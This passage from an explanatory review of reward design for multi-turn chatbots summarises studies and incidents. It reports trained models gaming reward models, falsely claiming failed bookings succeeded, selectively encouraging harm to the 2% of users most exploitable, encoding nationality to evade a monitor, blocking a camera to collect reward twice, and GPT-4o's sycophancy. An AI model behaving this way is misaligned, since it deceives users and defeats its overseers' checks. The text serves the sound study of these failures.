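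Only about one message in 1,000 receives a love reaction. The researchers collected a million messages, raised the share with a love reaction to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70B Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted love reaction.

| Weight on love | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
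|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 more reactions per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues write that the training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

The farewells arose because people often give a message a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, and training credited the farewell even when the earlier answers had earned the heart. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

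Chai's length reward has the opposite bias, towards keeping the conversation open. Training on the sum of love reactions over a conversation might discourage early farewells, because a user who has left can't react again. But it would also reward saying goodbye at every turn, and the most heavily trained model had already begun to repeat "bye" when users wrote something unclear.

### Judging advice after the consequences

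When users rate a conversation as it ends, they are often predicting how things will turn out. A shopper who has just heard that a television has 8K resolution rates the advice before the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that rewarding a chatbot for such ratings teaches it to raise users' expectations. They separate foresight value, which is how well the user expects things to turn out, from hindsight value, which is how well a separate world model predicts they will turn out. The chatbot's claims can influence the user's expectations, but they can't distort the world model's predictions if it never receives them.

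In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature had a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 gave 0.8.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does, the customer buys it expecting a utility of 1 but gets −1. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. The customer would therefore rate the lie above the honest answer before delivery, but below it afterwards.

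In the researchers' method, a language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy, learns whether the delivered product meets the requirement, and only then judges the conversation. CollabLLM also uses simulation to compute its reward, but it simulates only the rest of the conversation, not what happens afterward.

Liang and colleagues used DPO to train one 8B Llama 3 model on immediate judgements and another on hindsight judgements. They then recruited 200 people to each shop with one of the models.

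| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

This is strong evidence against relying on ratings at the end of a conversation. The two chatbots' ratings were indistinguishable, even though the first chatbot's customers would have done better on average by buying nothing.

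The shopping task suits the method unusually well because a single fact decides whether the advice was good, and the customer learns it immediately. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, so a simulator would have to guess the result. Wrong guesses wouldn't create an incentive for the chatbot to lie, but they could still reward bad advice.

People also have to notice the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations in which the model had actually distorted a user's actions or value judgements received a lower share of thumbs-up than average, but those in which it had distorted the user's beliefs about reality received a higher share. A likely reason is that people who still hold a false belief don't know they were misled, so waiting longer for their rating would not help.

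### Adding or averaging the scores of each turn

If no outcome is available for the whole conversation, a developer can score each reply with an ordinary reward model and combine the scores. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two good replies that score 0.9 each, or in five mediocre ones that score 0.5 each.

| Scores | Two good replies: sum | Five mediocre replies: sum | Two good replies: mean | Five mediocre replies: mean |
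|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After subtracting 1 from every score | −0.2 | −2.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Because reward-model scores have no fixed zero point, the sum can favour either conversation. The mean prefers the shorter one in both cases.

Averaging has its own problems. Nine replies that score 0.8 and one disastrous reply that scores 0 have a mean of 0.72, which is higher than the mean of ten adequate replies at 0.7. A model can also raise its mean by padding. If a necessary refusal scores 0.4, adding three pleasantries at 0.8 brings the mean up to 0.7. Averaging also removes only an error that is the same at every turn, so the model still has an incentive to steer users towards overrated kinds of message.

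### Why reward models for whole conversations are hard to train

A reward model that reads the entire conversation could, in principle, detect that one bad reply has ruined it. Training such a model requires comparisons between conversations. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that annotators need far more time to compare two long conversations than to compare two replies. Widely used preference datasets therefore contain mostly single exchanges, or longer conversations that differ only in the last reply.

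Such pairs contain little information about earlier turns. Suppose the score of a conversation is A for its earlier turns plus B for its last reply. Both conversations in a pair have the same earlier turns, so the difference between their scores is

(A + B₁) − (A + B₂) = B₁ − B₂.

The training loss is therefore the same whatever value the reward model gives A.

MUSIC creates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. It cuts an existing conversation at a random point and has Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the preferred version, the assistant answers what the user asked. In the other, the assistant changes each request into a related but different one and then answers that one well, so the conversation is fluent but the answers don't address the user's actual requests.

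Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on the mixture. To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and used the reward model to choose which to send. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, generally more strongly as the number of candidates grew. Adding the new pairs also raised accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mainly of single exchanges, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

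The gain may not come from spreading the differences over several turns, since the study had no comparison model trained on 31,000 extra ordinary pairs. Gemini also wrote the new data, simulated the users and judged the results. The bad conversations are bad at every turn, so a model that scored each reply separately could detect them. A harder and more useful contrast would be a reply that looks fine but causes trouble three turns later, like the direct answer to the football question.

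### Does multi-turn training stop a model from gaming the score?

Optimising hard against a learned reward usually exposes its flaws. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues studied this in clinical counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write one reply at a time and tested it on MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6. The MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 after 200 training steps, while the reward model's score kept rising. By then about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many asked several questions at once.

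Multi-turn training might have prevented this, because a reward model given earlier replies that all start with "Okay" could detect the repetition. In a second experiment, the policy therefore wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, and the reward was the mean score.

The result was much the same. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising, and the policy exploited some of the same patterns, including stacked questions and menus of options. Baldo and colleagues conclude that multi-turn training alone doesn't prevent gaming. The experiment supports this for per-reply scores, because it extended the horizon but kept the same reward model. It did not test a reward for the outcome of the conversation, such as whether the patient felt better a week later.

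Their own remedy, Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of replies, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and may write a new penalty. A second model checks every reply against the current list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered).

A penalty leaves the list once the policy stops triggering it. In single-turn training, the MindEval score after 200 steps was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without them. In multi-turn training, the score stayed high with penalties but declined without them. Two other judge models also rated the single-turn version with penalties higher. However, the largest gain was on the part of MindEval that marks down formulaic replies, which is close to what many of the penalties target. No patients or clinicians rated the conversations.

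Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which the rejected reply showed one of the habits they had found, then trained a new policy against the new reward model. MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy exploited this time were new.

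## Does training for long-run outcomes encourage manipulation?

A model scored on one reply can game the score only through that reply. If its reward also depends on what users do later, it can increase that reward by changing the users. For instance, a sales assistant rewarded for purchases may get more reward by making customers anxious about missing an offer.

The risk of manipulation is the main safety argument for keeping training myopic. With γ = 0 across turns, as in standard RLHF, a reply gets no extra reward for making the user more dependent or easier to please next week. The reply may still have that effect, but training doesn't favour it for that reason.

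Levine argued for goal-directed training and raised the danger of manipulation in the same essay. To reach a goal through conversation, a model has to learn how people respond, and it can use that knowledge to deceive as well as to help. Levine expected reinforcement learning to make bots significantly more effective at advertising, sales and disinformation than models that only imitate text. Even a harmless goal can be ambiguous. A support bot might learn to fix the customer's problem, or only to create "the customer's belief that their issue has been resolved". If the reward comes from the customer, training rewards both equally.

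Levine did not think all influence was bad, since a good support worker also persuades customers to keep going with a long repair. He suggested research into inferring a bot's aims from its conversations as a defence against harmful influence.

### Preferences that the system can change

An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function, so it can't describe a conversation that changes what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility. Their dynamic-reward MDP consists of

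⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states a person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect the person's judgement. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of moving from s and θ to s′ and θ′ after action a. R_θ is the reward function the person would apply while in cognitive state θ, so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another.

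In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. As he is now, Bob would rate this at −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further showing at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob's opinion at each moment supplies the reward, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

−100 + 100·(H − 1).

The total is −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three. With discounting and no fixed end, the total is positive whenever γ is above 0.5. A myopic system leaves Bob alone, as the safety argument predicts.

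The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he later came to like it, while the converted Bob would want the system always to show it. No policy is best by both standards, and the formal model doesn't determine which Bob's preferences should count. The same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise until a coach gets them started, and most people would welcome that influence.

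Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that makes the final verdict favourable |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
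| Natural-shifts reward | The person's, as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the person develop further, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how the person develops | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Can still reward influence that pays off at once, and limits ability |
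| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible cognitive state, all of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The failure of initial reward is perhaps the least expected, because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no incentive to change them. In another example, Derek most wants to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises reward by Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

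These invented cases prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function a person might have. Carroll and colleagues reasonably argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing an objective is difficult even with perfect information.

### Longer horizons can help or hurt

Carroll and colleagues also find that lengthening the horizon has effects in both directions. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take several steps, and allows more time to make up for an initial loss of reward, as with Bob. They prove a version of this for cases with two reward functions, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change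 once the horizon is long enough.

But a longer horizon can also reveal the downside of influence. Suppose one piece of clickbait gets 2 clicks today but disappoints the user, which reduces clicks to 0.5 on every later day. An honest recommendation gets 1 click every day. Clickbait has more total clicks after one or two days, the same number after three, and fewer from then on. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

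Even one-step training can reward converting Bob if he rates the response after it has changed his mind, because his rating then reflects his new views. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective for this reason, since annotators judge a response after reading it. They suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information can all raise scores in this way.

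### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn such behaviour in four settings. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on these ratings with KTO.

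| Setting | Length | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | 1 step | To encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | 2 steps | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 steps | To leave out the dangers so that the user would go ahead |
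| Political questions | 1 step | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Two of the settings last only one step, so the model learned to encourage drug use without any reward for later turns. The advice setting is closer to the long-run danger because simulated users who took the risk enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the model gained by changing what they did. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic.

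They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect better algorithms to make manipulation more effective. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that exploitable feedback is dangerous, but little evidence about whether a longer horizon increases the danger.

### Targeting a vulnerable minority

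In the first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only some users did. Even when those users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and give a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, while everyone else does the opposite. A model that gives everyone honest advice gets an average reward of 0.98, and one that encourages everyone gets 0.02. A model that encourages only the exploitable users gets 1, so training favors targeting them. Even a contextual bandit can learn to do this, because the user's background is part of the context. The harm is also hard to find by inspection, since someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no exploitable user.

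The obvious remedies had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and instead raised doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this.

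Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to be exploitable. But the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that real users can also favour conversations that mislead them.

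### One-step training with far-sighted approval

A fully myopic model would also miss useful plans, such as asking a clarifying question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the foresight without rewarding the model for later outcomes. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training optimises each step alone, but an overseer scores the step partly by how useful it seems for the future:

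π(s) = argmax_a [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ].

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning replaces r_A with the rewards that actually follow. The two approaches would choose the same actions if the overseer predicted those rewards perfectly. They differ when a plan earns reward in a way the overseer doesn't foresee. Annotators who judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, provide something close to r_A, so ordinary RLHF with far-sighted raters already resembles MONA.

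MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary one, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Both agents still have an incentive to impress whoever scores the current step.

In their first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes code that must pass them. The reward for the tests measures whether they are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the code then passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total rewards are 1.4 and 1.9, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA scores the two kinds equally at the first step, so it does not push the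 model towards the trivial ones.

In the experiment, ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had first told the model to write bad code so that it would have room to improve, and they acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned.

In the second test, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the rewrite by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA,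 the model's score was close to the best possible without knowing the nationality.

The third test is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original team's published data. An ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while a MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

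### Where the approval comes from

These results depend on the overseer judging each step without seeing its outcome. In a variation on the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result to score the rewritten application. The model again learned to encode nationality, this time in a form that influenced the frozen copy.

Turning a conversation into single-response problems is not enough to remove the incentive to manipulate if each response's score already includes later outcomes. IterPO's scores come from how earlier conversations ended, which is close to the version that failed. A sales assistant trained this way could still learn to make a customer anxious and then exploit that anxiety in its next message. CollabLLM raises the same problem because it scores responses using simulated futures. Farquhar and colleagues think that scoring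 a step by having the model play out the rest in a simulator loses most of MONA's benefit.

A model trained with MONA can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say that a Go program trained this way would have had difficulty finding a move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In early 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, since developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

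Heath replaced the grid's perfect overseer with one learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent had learned little and the result doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

### The GPT-4o episode

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

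OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual one-step training. The April version of the model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

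OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial alone, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It does show that one-step training can still produce a model that tells people what they want to hear.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' response.

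Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar findings. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that chat models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and gave some evidence that RLHF contributes. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. It was still unclear how much sycophancy comes from RLHF and how much from the pretraining text.

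Flattery is rewarded immediately, so none of this contradicts the narrower argument for myopia, which concerns delayed rewards. Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a problem that MONA can't solve, because choosing a single pleasing response takes only one step.

### Could long-run rewards discourage flattery?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The reasoning, as with clickbait, is that if flattery eventually hurts the user, a reward that covers the later harm should discourage it.

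Training for long-run outcomes discourages manipulation only if the harm shows up in the reward. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. Praise earns a rating of 1 now and −1 when the plan fails, while honest criticism earns 0.4 now and 0 later. With a discount factor of γ, praise is worth 1 − γ, so criticism is better when γ is above 0.6. Now suppose the model can persuade half of the users it praises to blame bad luck, so that they give a later rating of 0 instead of −1. Praise is then worth 1 − 0.5γ on average, which is at least 0.5, so it is better than criticism at every value of γ. Counting later ratings also rewards the model for learning to make this excuse, because the excuse raises those ratings.

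The shopping experiment that used hindsight feedback left no room for such an excuse, because the delivered television either had the required feature or didn't. Farquhar and colleagues still object to hindsight feedback for future, superhuman systems, because a model scored on outcomes can gain by arranging ones that look good. They would rather keep judgements based on foresight and deal with flattery by other means. For current assistants, the evidence tends to favour hindsight feedback. Flattery caused trouble in a product with 500 million weekly users, while the multi-step cases above come from environments that researchers built to produce them. Hindsight feedback seems worth the risk where a plain fact can show whether the advice was good.

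Most personal advice has no such fact. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should still offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. They would measure outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. Users could ask the model to act as a coach that challenges them, and could overrule it. In support, *Position* cites research in which people readily took a chatbot's personal advice but ended up no better off, and other work in which sycophantic models made users more dependent.

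This is a good argument against relying on immediate approval, but the paper doesn't test the alternative. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that well-being is slow and difficult to observe, which makes credit assignment hard and tempts developers to substitute something easier to measure.

A model could also improve some of these measures by changing the user. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, so she would report little regret in a survey and the assistant would appear successful. Blood tests might still show that her health had suffered, which is a reason to include measures that don't depend on the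 user's opinion.

Companies already optimise products other than chatbots for users' long-run behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest uses in several of its recommendation systems. One reward favours recommendations that lead people to use the service for purposes beyond their established interests, so changing what users do is part of the goal. In live tests, the rewards improved measures of engagement and retention, but these measures would rise whether people found more that they valued or formed a habit they would rather not have.
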